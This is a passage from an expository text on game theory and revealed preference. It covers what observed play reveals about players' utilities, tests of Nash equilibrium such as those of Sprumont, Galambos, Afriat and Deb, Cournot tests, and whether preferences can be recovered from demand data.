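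Randomised play also contains information about the strength of preferences. Suppose we cube all the payoffs in the stag hunt, so that hunting stag together pays 27 instead of 3, while the payoffs of 1 and 0 stay the same. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are still equilibria. But in the mixed equilibrium, each hunter now hunts stag with probability 1/28 instead of 1/4, because a smaller chance of catching a stag is now enough to make hunting stag as attractive as hunting hare.

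### Three kinds of equivalence

Morris and Ui (2003), in *Best Response Equivalence*, work out how much an observer could learn from such choices under uncertainty. They consider what a player would choose given each possible belief, where a belief is a probability distribution over the others' actions. They define three kinds of equivalence between games, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Two games are best-response equivalent if each action is a best response to the same beliefs in both. This is strategic equivalence as defined above, except that a belief may treat the actions of several opponents as correlated.
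- They are better-response equivalent if, for every *pair* of actions, each player prefers the first to the second under the same beliefs in both.
- They are von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalent if each player's utilities differ only by a positive scale and a shift.

The second definition matters most for an observer who can vary the constraints. A player's best choice from a set of actions is the one the player prefers to each of the others, so players in better-response equivalent games make the same choices from every set. Best-response equivalence guarantees this only for the full set of actions.

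Morris and Ui illustrate the gap with a game in which both players have three actions and the same payoff table. The numbers $x$ and $y$ can be any positive numbers:

| Own action | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | $-x$ | $-2x$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $-2y$ | $-y$ | $y$ |

Action 2 always gives a payoff of zero. Action 1 is better if the probability that the other player chooses 1 is greater than the probability of 2 plus twice the probability of 3. This condition doesn't depend on $x$, because $x$ multiplies every payoff in the row. Similarly, the condition for preferring action 3 to action 2 doesn't depend on $y$. Actions 1 and 3 can't both be better than action 2, so the player never has to compare their payoffs with each other. The best responses, and therefore the equilibria, are the same for all positive $x$ and $y$.

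If the player loses action 2, the sizes of $x$ and $y$ start to matter. If the other player can only play 2, action 1 pays $-x$ and action 3 pays $-y$, so the player picks action 3 if $x$ is larger and action 1 if $y$ is larger. If both players lose action 2 instead, the mixed equilibrium has each player choosing action 1 half the time when $x = y$, and seven times in twelve when $x = 3$ and $y = 1$.

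Two utility functions are better-response equivalent if they lead a player to make the same choice from every pair of actions under every belief. Morris and Ui show that, for almost all finite games without strictly dominated actions, this is the same as von Neumann–Morgenstern equivalence. (An action is strictly dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do.) An observer who saw all these choices would therefore know the player's utilities, apart from scale and shift.

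The beliefs that make a player indifferent between two actions form a flat surface in the space of beliefs, and the position of that surface fixes the payoff differences between the actions up to a positive factor. In almost all games, this factor must be the same for each pair among actions 1, 2 and 3, because the difference between 1 and 3 must equal the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3.

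If one action strictly dominates another, no belief makes the player indifferent between them, so the observer can't measure where the player would switch. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 2 by defecting on a cooperator and 1 by defecting on a defector. Any other two positive gains, such as 200 and 0.01, would lead to the same choices under every belief. The observer therefore can't learn how strong the temptation to defect is, just as they can't learn how much the player values the other's cooperation.

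Data this rich would be hard to get, because restricting one player usually changes what the others do. Hammond, in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, credits this objection to Mariotti and describes a way round it. With some probability, the game changes so that player $i$ faces a different decision, in effect a bet on what the others have chosen. Only player $i$ knows about the change or is affected by it, so the others have no reason to act differently. Hammond wanted to justify expected utility as a theory of how people play games, but an experimenter could use the same method to see how a player responds to fixed behaviour by the others.

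### Continuous actions

The three-action example has a counterpart when each player picks a number from an interval. Morris and Ui assume that under any belief, a player's expected utility rises to a peak and then falls. Multiplying the slope of the utility function by any positive weight that depends only on the player's own action then leaves the peak in place.

In the bridge example, firm 1 would ideally send 1,000 lorries, and its utility was $-(x_1 - 1)^2$. Suppose instead that sending too many is ten times as bad as sending too few, so that above 1,000 the utility is $-10(x_1 - 1)^2$. If a capacity limit or a minimum restricts the firm to an interval, it picks the number nearest to 1,000 with either utility, so an observer cannot tell the two utilities apart by varying these limits.

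A gap in the feasible set can reveal a difference in how much the firm dislikes excess. Suppose the firm must choose between a contract for 800 lorries and one for 1,100. With the original utility, it loses 0.04 from the first and 0.01 from the second, so it chooses the second. If excess is ten times as bad, it loses 0.1 from the second, so it chooses the first. What the observer can learn therefore depends on the kind of constraints as well as their number.

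### Transformations that work for every game

Scale and shift preserve the equilibria of every game. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, Tewolde and Conitzer (2024) ask whether any other transformation does. They consider finite games with fixed players and actions, and they allow mixed strategies. A transformation is separable if a player's new payoff at a joint action depends only on that player's old payoff at the same joint action. The rule can differ between players and between joint actions, and it need not be continuous.

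They prove that a separable transformation preserves the set of Nash equilibria of *every* such game if and only if it is a positive affine transformation, their name for a change of scale and shift. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for a separable transformation to preserve every player's best responses in every game.

The proof starts with a game in which every player's payoff is constant. Every combination of strategies is then an equilibrium, and this remains true after the payoffs are transformed only if the transformation of a player's payoffs doesn't depend on that player's own action. Next, the proof gives everyone except player $i$ a constant payoff. A combination of strategies is then an equilibrium exactly when player $i$ plays a best response, so a transformation that preserves equilibria must also preserve best responses. Finally, one opponent chooses between two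 actions by tossing a fair coin, so that player $i$ weighs a gain in one case against an equal loss in the other. To keep player $i$ indifferent in all such games, the transformation must turn equal payoff differences into equal differences, and the only increasing functions that do so are straight lines.

Both conditions in the theorem are necessary. If the transformation only had to work for one game, Morris and Ui's table would be a counterexample, since changing $x$ from 1 to 3 preserves the equilibria of that game but is not a change of scale and shift. Without separability, setting the payoffs of strictly dominated actions to a large negative number would be a counterexample. This preserves the equilibria of every game, but it is not separable because finding the dominated actions requires comparing payoffs across joint actions.

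Tewolde and Conitzer also give a pair of games that have the same equilibrium but different best responses. In both, the row player gets 2 from top and 3 from bottom if the column player plays left, and 0 from top and 1 from bottom if the column player plays right, so the row player always plays bottom. Against bottom, the column player gets 0 from left and 1 from right, so the only equilibrium of either game is bottom and right. Against top, the column player gets 2 from left in both games, but right gives 3 in the first game (a prisoner's dilemma) and 1 in the second. An observer could therefore tell the games apart by making the row player play top, since the column player would then play right in the first game and left in the second.

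It can be hard even to determine whether two candidate utility profiles are strategically equivalent. Checking whether they differ only in scale and shift is easy, because that just requires solving linear equations. For two-player games, Tewolde and Conitzer cite a method by Liu that quickly checks whether the profiles have the same best responses. For three or more players, they prove that this check is co-NP-hard and that deciding whether a given action is ever a best response is NP-hard, so neither problem can be solved in polynomial time unless P = NP.

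A test for whether two games have the same best responses can also determine whether an action is ever a best response. Lowering an action's payoffs below all others in the game leaves the best responses unchanged exactly when the action was never a best response. Tewolde and Conitzer cite a proof by Du that deciding whether two games have the same equilibria is co-NP-hard, even for two-player games.

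### Predicting responses to new constraints

An observer doesn't need to know the scale and shift to work out which outcomes will be equilibria under a new constraint. Utility profiles that differ only in scale and shift have the same equilibria as each other when a road closes or a bridge gets wider. So if the data determine the utilities up to scale and shift, they also determine the set of equilibria under any new constraints on the same actions.

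When that set contains several equilibria, predicting which one the players will choose may require more information. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) notes that two games have the same equilibria if players gain the same amounts in both from changing their own actions, but that the efficiency of those equilibria may differ between the games. In the stag hunt, subtracting 3 from a hunter's payoff whenever the partner hunts stag leaves both equilibria in place. But hunting stag together now pays 0 and hunting hare together pays 1, so both hunters would prefer hare. Someone who expects players to settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone would predict stag in the original game and hare in this one. That prediction depends on the shift, which the equilibrium conditions don't reveal.

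The scale matters for predicting the effect of tolls and taxes, which are amounts of money. Suppose firm 1 pays a bridge toll of 1 per thousand lorries, in the units of its original utility. It then cuts its traffic from 1,000 lorries to 500. If its utility were ten times as large, it would cut only to 950, even though it would behave identically under every capacity limit with either utility. An observer who sees how players respond to known payments can also learn the scale, but *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shift still cannot be learned.

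## Can observed play contradict the assumption of equilibrium?

A single observation always fits some utility function unless the observer restricts which ones are allowed, so contradictions come from comparing observations. Suppose a hunter's partner hunts stag every day. On Monday the hunter can go after stag or hare, and chooses stag. On Tuesday the hunter can also fish, and chooses hare. Unless the hunter is indifferent between stag and hare, Monday's choice means that the hunter prefers stag to hare and Tuesday's means the reverse, so no fixed utility function fits both days.

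If the partner had hunted hare on Tuesday, the hunter's choices would not contradict equilibrium, since the hunter may want to do whatever the partner does. To refute equilibrium, an observer therefore has to compare situations in which the other players' actions are the same, or assume something about how those actions affect the player's utility.

### All the equilibria of every restricted game

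*On the testable implications of collective choice theories* (Sprumont, 2000) gives the most complete test, which applies to finite games. It uses a joint choice function $f$. For every combination $B$ of available actions, with at least one action per player, $f(B)$ is the set of joint actions that the players choose. The function is Nash rationalisable if some preferences make $f(B)$ exactly the set of pure Nash equilibria of the game restricted to $B$, for every $B$, so no available joint action outside $f(B)$ can be an equilibrium.

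Sprumont found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, states them as follows:

- Persistence under contraction: if the players choose a joint action from $B$, they also choose it from any smaller $B'$ that still contains it. If only one player has a choice in $B$, and at least one of that player's choices survives in $B'$, the player also chooses nothing new from $B'$.
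- Persistence under expansion: if the players choose a joint action from both $B$ and $B'$, they also choose it when each of them may use any action from either.

Equilibrium play satisfies both. Taking actions away from a player only removes opportunities to deviate. If two sets of actions are merged, any deviation in the merged game was already available in one of the two original games, where the player had no reason to make it.

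The rule against new choices applies to only one player at a time because restricting the actions in a game can create new equilibria. Suppose that in the stag hunt, hunter 1 can also steal the partner's catch. Hunter 1 gets 2 from stealing if the partner hunts hare and 0 if the partner hunts stag. A partner whose hare is stolen gets −1, but would have got 0 from hunting stag. Hunting hare together is then no longer an equilibrium, because hunter 1 would rather steal. Stealing isn't part of any equilibrium either, so the only one left is hunting stag together. Banning stealing would make hunting hare together an equilibrium again, even though nobody was stealing.

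Some data fail the test because players randomise. In matching pennies, if the row player can show only one side of the coin, the column player will show the other. When both players can choose freely, at least one of them wants to switch at each of the four outcomes, so any single outcome the observer records violates persistence under contraction. The players may still be in a mixed equilibrium, so a violation refutes only equilibrium in pure strategies.

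Sprumont shows that with two players, if behaviour is Nash rationalisable and always yields a single joint action, some other preferences make the same joint actions Pareto optimal. An observer who finds that two firms pass the test for Nash equilibrium therefore cannot rule out collusion. Some behaviour, however, fits cooperation but not Nash equilibrium.

Observers can test stricter notions of equilibrium when players move in turn. Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, give the conditions for subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players' plans are best responses at every point in the game, including points they never reach. Ray and Snyder (2003), in *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games*, distinguish these conditions from those for Nash equilibrium. One of their examples can be read as a firm deciding whether to enter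 a market, where the incumbent would then either tolerate it or start a price war. The newcomer stays out when both responses are possible, but enters when a price war is impossible. Once the newcomer is in, the incumbent tolerates it even when it could start a price war. Staying out is a Nash equilibrium if the newcomer expects a price war, but it is not subgame-perfect, because the incumbent's choices show that it would not start one. If the newcomer also entered when a price war was certain, staying out would not fit Nash equilibrium either.

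All these tests require the observer to know which game the players are playing. Nishimura (2019) describes a result by Bossert and Sprumont for an observer who sees only the outcomes and knows neither the rules nor the number of players. For such an observer, any pattern of choices fits some game in which the players move in turn and correctly foresee each other's moves.

### Opposed interests

Lee considers two players with exactly opposed interests, so that whenever one player prefers one outcome to another, the other player has the reverse preference. Observed play must then satisfy only one additional condition, interchangeability. If $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ are both in $f(B)$, then $(a, b')$ and $(a', b)$ must be in it too.

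The coordination version of matching pennies violates this, because both players choosing heads and both choosing tails are equilibria and the two mismatches are not. Let HT mean that the row player chooses heads and the column player chooses tails, and similarly for the other outcomes. The row player prefers HH to TH, because otherwise HH would not be an equilibrium. The column player prefers TT to TH, so if the players' interests are opposed, the row player must prefer TH to TT. Similarly, the row player prefers TT to HT, and because the column player prefers HH to HT, the row player must prefer HT to HH. The row player's preferences would then run in a circle, HH over TH over TT over HT over HH, which is impossible. An observer can therefore tell whether the players are rivals or partners from this pair of pure equilibria, but not from the half-and-half equilibrium.

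Lee suggests using the condition in experiments where the money payoffs are known but the subjects' aims are not. If the payoffs are symmetric and each subject cares only about how much more they earn than the other, their interests are exactly opposed, whatever the amounts.

To test interchangeability, the observer needs the complete joint choice function. Lee gives an example in which player 1 has the actions U, M and D and player 2 has L, C and R. When D is unavailable they choose (M, R), and when L is unavailable they choose (U, C). Neither game has two equilibria, so neither violates interchangeability. But in the game where D and L are both unavailable, which the observer never saw, (M, R) and (U, C) would both have to be equilibria. Interchangeability would then require (M, C) and (U, R) to be equilibria too, and the players' choices in smaller games rule those out.

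### When some games go unobserved

*The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability* (Galambos, 2011) studies tests that do not need observations of play in every restricted game. Suppose the players choose a joint action $s$ in some observed game, and player $i$ could have reached $s'$ by changing only their own action. Then player $i$ has revealed a preference for $s$ over $s'$. If player $i$ has also revealed a preference for $s'$ over $s''$, they have revealed one for $s$ over $s''$ through a chain. Galambos's condition, I-Congruence, requires the players to choose every joint action that each player has revealed, directly or through a chain, to be at least as good as everything they could switch to.

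I-Congruence is necessary and sufficient as long as the collection of observed games is closed. This means that for each observed game, the observer also sees what each player does alone against every fixed combination of the others' actions in it. Without these one-player games, data can satisfy I-Congruence and still fit no preferences at all. Galambos gives an example with four observed games:

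| Player 1 can choose | Player 2 can choose | Their only choice |
|---|---|---|
| up or down | left or middle | down, left |
| up or down | middle or right | up, right |
| up | left or middle | up, middle |
| down | middle or right | down, middle |

No preferences fit these choices, even though every chain of revealed preferences is consistent. Suppose player 2 plays middle. If player 1 likes up at least as much as down, then (up, middle) is an equilibrium of the first game, because the third game shows that player 2 prefers middle to left when player 1 plays up. But the players don't choose it there. If player 1 instead prefers down, then (down, middle) is an equilibrium of the second game, because the fourth game shows that player 2 prefers middle to right when player 1 plays down. The players don't choose that either. If the observer had seen player 1 choose between up and down against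 middle, a test of I-Congruence would have detected the contradiction.

This kind of reasoning is computationally hard in general. A chosen outcome shows definite facts about every player's preferences, but an outcome the players did not choose shows only that at least one of them would have gained by switching to another action. In a two-player game with three actions per player and one chosen outcome, each of the eight other outcomes gives an "or" statement with four parts, one for each of the two switches available to each player.

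Galambos proves that deciding whether any preferences fit the observed play is NP-complete, even with two players. The proof starts from 3SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to be true. Galambos converts each clause into a game with one outcome that must not be an equilibrium, and only three possible switches of action by a player can rule it out. Additional games (at most 30 per clause in total) keep the players' preferences consistent with a single setting of the variables. Preferences that fit the observed play exist exactly when the clauses have a solution, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP.

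Unless P = NP, this also rules out a general axiom as simple as I-Congruence. A computer can check in polynomial time any condition made up of comparisons between observed choices and chains of such comparisons (formally, first-order logic with transitive closure). If such a condition were necessary and sufficient for all data, it would provide the polynomial-time test that Galambos's proof excludes. There may still be a long list of forbidden patterns. *General revealed preference theory* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2017) studies when an economic theory's implications take a universal form and when a procedure can list them one by one, and applies the result to Nash equilibrium.

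The "or" statements arise because the observer assumes that the players' choices include every equilibrium. An observer who sees one equilibrium per game, and allows for others, learns nothing from the fact that an outcome did not occur. This makes the test easy. Ignoring ties, the observer takes each player in turn, groups the observations by what the others did, and checks each group for circular preferences. But the test can contradict equilibrium only if some group contains more than one observation.

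### Choosing numbers from an interval

With continuous actions, the others' behaviour hardly ever repeats exactly. In Carvajal's setting, where players pick numbers between changing limits and have continuous, strongly concave utilities, equilibrium play has three implications. All of them compare two observations in which everyone except player $i$ did exactly the same thing:

- If each of player $i$'s two choices was available in both observations, the choices must be equal.
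- If player $i$ chose a number above the lower limit in one observation, and the upper limit in the other is no higher than that number, player $i$ must choose the upper limit in the other.
- If player $i$ chose a number below the upper limit in one observation, and the lower limit in the other is no lower than that number, player $i$ must choose the lower limit in the other.

The last two follow from concavity. If a player could have chosen a smaller number but didn't, their utility rises all the way up to the number they chose, so a tighter cap will bind.

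Data can violate these conditions, so the hypothesis of equilibrium play is testable. But any data set satisfies them if at least two players change their actions between every pair of observations. For example, if two players pick their numbers uniformly at random between their limits, the probability that either ever picks the same number twice is zero, so none of the conditions ever applies.

Under the same assumptions, no test can reject data that satisfy the conditions, because Carvajal shows how to construct utilities that explain any such data. The construction assigns player $i$ an ideal action for each combination of the others' actions in the data. This is the action player $i$ took or, where the limits were binding, one that explains the choice. Since there are only finitely many such combinations, a continuous function $\Phi_i$ can pass through all the ideal actions. The utility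 $-(x_i - \Phi_i(x_{-i}))^2$ then makes every observed action a best response. Carvajal can also choose $\Phi_i$ to be flat around each observed combination, so that no other equilibrium lies close to an observed one.

The third day of the bridge example contradicted the model only because each firm had a fixed ideal. If a firm's ideal can depend on its rival's traffic, and firm 2 sent 500 lorries on the second day and 501 on the third, then firm 1's ideal may have risen from 1,000 lorries to 1,200 when its rival sent one more, and there is no contradiction. Such a large change is hard to believe, but continuity does not rule it out.

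Carvajal also shows that, under similar concavity assumptions, no finite data set can refute the hypothesis that the players cooperate and always reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. The proof works by giving one player interests that conflict with everyone else's at every observed outcome, so that no change from any of those outcomes benefits all the players. So even if the players pass the test for equilibrium, the observer can't tell whether they are acting independently or cooperating.

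A stronger test needs assumptions about how players respond to one another. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, assume only the direction of the response. In their model of two firms deciding whether to enter a market, better conditions encourage entry and a rival's entry discourages it. If both firms enter a market when conditions are poor, each finds entry worthwhile despite the other. Both would also enter if conditions were better, and no other outcome would be an equilibrium. The share of markets that both firms enter therefore cannot fall as conditions improve, provided the mix of payoff functions across markets stays the same. The test doesn't require a formula for profits or an assumption about which equilibrium firms pick when there are several. Lazzati and colleagues apply it to airlines' decisions about which routes to serve.

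### One buyer with changing prices

Economists have a much sharper test for a person who makes decisions alone. A buyer faces prices $p^t$ in observation $t$, has a budget of 1 and buys the quantities $x^t$. A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 tells the observer whether a single utility function can account for all the purchases. In the version given by Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, the utility must increase with the quantity of every good, and it exists if and only if there are numbers $v^t$ and $\lambda^t > 0$ such that

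$$v^s \;\le\; v^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t) \qquad \text{for all observations } s \text{ and } t.$$

Here $v^t$ is the buyer's utility in observation $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is the multiplier on the budget. For a smooth concave utility, the inequalities hold because the gradient at $x^t$ equals $\lambda^t p^t$ by the first-order condition, and a concave function never rises above its tangent.

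In the other direction, any numbers that satisfy the inequalities give a utility function that fits:

$$\hat u(x) = \min_t \big\{ v^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t) \big\}.$$

The inequalities make $\hat u(x^t)$ equal to $v^t$. Anything else the buyer could afford in observation $t$ costs no more than $x^t$ did, so its utility is at most $v^t$. Since $\hat u$ is concave, if any increasing utility function fits a finite number of purchases, a concave one does too, so we can never tell from those purchases that the buyer's utility is not concave.

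Consider two goods with prices of 1 and ½ in the first observation and ½ and 1 in the second. The buyer might mainly buy whichever good is cheaper, or whichever is dearer:

| | Bought at prices (1, ½) | Bought at prices (½, 1) | Cost of each purchase at the other prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the cheaper good | (½, 1) | (1, ½) | 1.25 |
| Mainly the dearer good | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.9) | 0.65 |

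A buyer who chooses the cheaper good each time passes the test, because neither purchase was affordable when the buyer made the other. A buyer who chooses the more expensive good each time fails, because the purchase from the other observation would have cost only 0.65. Each purchase would then have to be strictly worse than the other, which is impossible.

People make mistakes, and one mistake can be enough to fail the test. Krishnamurthy describes several measures of how serious a failure is. Afriat's index is the largest share of the budget consistent with rational use. For the buyer of the more expensive good it is 0.65, as if the buyer were wasting 35 per cent of the budget. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest fraction of the observations that are consistent with one another, which is one half here.

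### Players who share a potential

Afriat's theorem doesn't apply directly to a player in a game, because the others' actions change what the player wants. A version by Rahul Deb, which Krishnamurthy also sets out, applies when the game has a concave potential. A potential is a single function $V$ of the joint action that rises whenever a player makes a change that benefits that player:

$$u_i(y_i, x_{-i}) > u_i(x_i, x_{-i}) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V(y_i, x_{-i}) > V(x_i, x_{-i}).$$

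In the bridge example, the sum of the two firms' utilities is a concave potential, since each firm's ideal is independent of the other's traffic. The coordination game with pennies also has a potential, the payoff that both players receive. Matching pennies has no potential, because a potential would have to rise whenever a player gains by switching, and in this game such switches can lead back to where they started. From two heads, the column player gains by switching to tails, and then the row player gains by doing the same. The column player then gains by switching back to heads, and then so does the row player, which returns them to two heads.

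Suppose that in each observation all the players face the same prices, and each has a budget of 1. Deb's theorem states that the data fit equilibrium play in a game with an increasing, concave potential if and only if there are numbers $V^t$ and $\lambda_i^t > 0$ such that

$$V^s \;\le\; V^t + \sum_i \lambda_i^t\, p^t \cdot (x_i^s - x_i^t) \qquad \text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

The players share the potential levels $V^t$, but each has their own multiplier. With $n$ players and $T$ observations, a linear program has to find $(n+1)T$ numbers that satisfy $T^2$ inequalities. If it succeeds, the observer can construct a potential as before:

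$$\hat V(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \min_t \Big\{ V^t + \sum_i \lambda_i^t\, p^t \cdot (x_i - x_i^t) \Big\}.$$

If every player's utility is $\hat V$, each observed joint action is an equilibrium, because no combination of affordable purchases gives a higher value of $\hat V$.

Now let two players face the prices in the table. If both mainly buy the cheaper good, each player's purchases from one observation would have cost 0.25 too much in the other. With all multipliers equal to 1, the inequalities become

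$$V^2 - V^1 \le 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad V^1 - V^2 \le 0.5,$$

where the superscripts number the observations. The data pass, and either outcome may have the higher potential. Larger multipliers would allow a larger gap in either direction.

If both players mainly buy the more expensive good, each right-hand side is −0.35 times the sum of that observation's two multipliers. The multipliers are positive, so each outcome must have a lower potential than the other. This is impossible, so the data fail the test.

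The most interesting case is when player 1 mainly buys the dearer good and player 2 the cheaper. With equal multipliers, both right-hand sides are −0.35 + 0.25 = −0.1 times the common multiplier, and the inequalities cannot hold. But if player 1's multiplier is 1 and player 2's is 2, both right-hand sides are −0.35 + 0.5 = 0.15, so the data pass. Taking $V^1 = V^2 = 0$, the constructed potential is

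$$\hat V = \min\{\, z_a + \tfrac12 z_b,\;\; \tfrac12 z_a + z_b \,\} - 3, \qquad z = x_1 + 2x_2,$$

where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are the amounts of the two goods. It is as if the players put everything into a shared larder in which player 2's purchases count double, and whichever good is scarcer there is worth twice as much per unit. In the first observation player 2 mainly buys the second good, which leaves the first one scarce. The first good costs twice as much, but it is also worth twice as much, so player 1 loses nothing by buying it. In the second observation the goods change places. Player 1's reversal made no sense for someone choosing alone, but player 2's change of behaviour can explain it.

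Even the failure in the second case refutes only equilibrium in a game with a concave potential, not equilibrium in general. Suppose each player wants the goods in the same proportions as the other has bought them. If one buys 0.9 and 0.2, the other's best choice at those prices is also 0.9 and 0.2. The same is true of 0.2 and 0.9 at the other prices, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria.

The joint test can also be easy to pass. If one player's purchases satisfy Afriat's inequalities with some slack in each, multiplying that player's numbers by a large enough factor makes the joint inequalities hold whatever the others buy. In the larder example, this works whenever player 2's multiplier is at least 1.4 times player 1's. Because one such player is enough for the group to pass even if all the others are inconsistent, an observer should also test each player separately.

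Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks*, applied both Afriat's test and Deb's test to electricity data from Ontario. They treated the province's ten distribution zones as players and used 79 days of data starting in January 2014. The two goods were electricity used before noon and after noon, each with its average price for the day. No zone passed Afriat's test on its own. Measurement error could plausibly explain six of the failures, but in the other four zones (Essa, West, Toronto and East) the errors required were too large compared with average consumption. The ten zones together passed Deb's test.

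No single zone can account for the joint result, since each one failed when tested alone. But the joint test also has ten multipliers to adjust for each day instead of one, and the zones' consumption changed from day to day. The result is consistent with zones responding to one another, as Gharehshiran and colleagues suggest, but it is only modest evidence of this. Gharehshiran and colleagues chose to test for a concave potential because, as they note from Deb's work, most data satisfy the restrictions that Nash equilibrium alone imposes.

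Both theorems assume linear budgets. Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli have extended Afriat's theorem to nonlinear ones.

### Firms that compete on quantity

When theory specifies how rivals affect one another, a test can be strict even if no behaviour is repeated. In the Cournot model, firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The price depends on their total output, and rivals' output affects a firm's profit only by lowering that price. In *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) developed linear programs to test this model.

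The observer sees the market price and each firm's output on several occasions. Demand may change between them, but the firms' cost functions stay the same and are convex, so that marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) never falls as output grows. Let $P^t$ be the price, $q_i^t$ firm $i$'s output and $c_i^t$ its marginal cost. If an extra unit of output lowers the price by $m^t$, the first-order condition for an active firm is

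$$P^t - c_i^t = m^t q_i^t.$$

The price drop $m^t$ is the same for every firm, so the firms' profit margins must be proportional to their outputs.

Suppose the price is 12 on the first occasion, when firm 1 produces 30 units and firm 2 produces 90. Firm 1's margin must be a third of firm 2's. Firm 2's margin can't exceed 12, since its marginal cost isn't negative, so firm 1's margin is at most 4 and its marginal cost is at least 8. On the second occasion the price is 7 and firm 1 produces 40. Because costs are convex, its marginal cost is still at least 8, so it loses money on its last unit. A firm in a Cournot equilibrium would never do that, so the data contradict the model whatever firm 2 produces on the second occasion.

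The first occasion alone could not have refuted the model, but it put firm 1's marginal cost between 8 and 12. Likewise, the linear programs of Carvajal and colleagues give information about costs whenever the data pass the test.

A failure may mean that firms are colluding or that their costs changed. The working paper *Revealed preference tests of the Cournot model* therefore includes tests for firms whose costs vary between observations, as well as for markets with several products. Carvajal and colleagues applied the tests to the crude oil market to check that the tests were strict enough to reject real data. Errors in recorded output can also cause a failure. Martinez (2022), in *Cournot rationalizability and measurement error*, points out that ignoring these errors leads to too many rejections, and designs a statistical version of the test that allows for them.

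## What does changing the players' constraints reveal?

Data that pass a test for equilibrium usually fit many utility profiles. An observer can narrow them down by watching the same players under different constraints. When a player has one active constraint, the observation gives the direction of that player's utility gradient at one joint action. Other constraints lead to other joint actions, and with enough of these directions the observer can work out which of a player's own actions that player likes equally well.

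### From slopes to indifference curves

Consider a player whose opponents' actions stay fixed. The player splits a budget between amounts $a$ and $b$ of two goods, at prices $p_a$ and $p_b$. By the first-order condition, the gradient of the player's utility is a positive multiple of the prices. The observer doesn't know the multiplier $\lambda$, but dividing one component of the gradient by the other removes it:

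$$\frac{\partial u/\partial a}{\partial u/\partial b} = \frac{\lambda p_a}{\lambda p_b} = \frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which the player would trade the second good for the first. An indifference curve joins bundles (combinations of amounts) that the player likes equally. At the chosen bundle, the indifference curve therefore has slope $-p_a/p_b$, the same as the budget line. If the constraint is curved, the two slopes still match at the chosen bundle.

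Suppose the player spends half the budget on each good, whatever the prices. Then $p_a a = p_b b$, so the player chooses $(a, b)$ when the price ratio $p_a/p_b$ is $b/a$. The indifference curves satisfy

$$\frac{db}{da} = -\frac{b}{a},$$

and the solutions are the curves on which $ab$ is constant. The player prefers bundles with a larger product. The utility function could be $ab$, $\ln a + \ln b$ or any other increasing function of $ab$.

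With more than two goods the curves become surfaces, and the observed slopes have to fit together. Hosoya (2024), in *Non-smooth integrability theory*, gives a way to compute a utility function from a consumer's purchases. Let $f(p, m)$ be the bundle the consumer buys at prices $p$ with income $m$. Move the prices gradually from $p$ to some reference prices $\bar p$, and adjust the income $c$ along the way so that the consumer stays equally well off:

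$$\dot c(t) = f\big((1-t)p + t\bar p,\; c(t)\big)\cdot(\bar p - p), \qquad c(0) = m.$$

When prices change slightly, the cost of the current bundle changes by the quantities bought times the price changes, and the equation adjusts income by the same amount. The final income $c(1)$ is the utility of the original bundle. For the player who spends half their income on each good, with both reference prices equal to 1, this utility is $2\sqrt{ab}$, which ranks bundles by the product of their two quantities.

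### When the same choices mean the same preferences

Even if the observer knows the slope at every point, more than one set of curves may fit. For example, both $y = 0$ and $y = x^3$ solve $dy/dx = 3y^{2/3}$ and pass through the origin. *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior* (Mas-Colell, 1977) gives an example with preferences, and *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) attributes this example to Lloyd Shapley. Two consumers buy the same bundles at all prices and incomes, but they rank some pair of bundles in opposite order. Neither has obviously strange tastes, since both always want more and prefer mixtures to extremes.

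Mas-Colell also found a condition that rules this out. Malhotra, Kübler and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, write it as follows. Let $R(z)$ be the set of bundles at least as good as $z$, and let $\delta$ measure the distance from a bundle to a set. In any bounded region away from zero amounts, there must be numbers $H$ and $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

$$\delta(x, R(z)) \le H\,\delta(y, R(z))$$

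whenever the consumer is indifferent between $x$ and $y$, and $z$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. In words, if two neighbouring indifference surfaces are some distance apart in one place, they can't be almost touching in another. Mas-Colell proved that under this Lipschitz condition, two continuous, monotone and strictly convex preferences that lead to the same purchases must be the same preference.

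Smooth utility functions of the usual kind satisfy the condition, but the observer has to assume it holds, because no finite number of purchases can show that it fails. Hosoya (2020), in *Recoverability revisited*, uses a condition on the purchases themselves. At given prices, purchases must not change arbitrarily fast with income, and the consumer must buy a wide enough range of bundles as prices and income vary.

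Shapley's two consumers would be easy to tell apart if the observer could offer them a choice between just $x$ and $y$. Chambers and colleagues point out that the problem comes from observing choices on budget lines, and that direct comparisons between two bundles avoid it.

### How much finite data can settle

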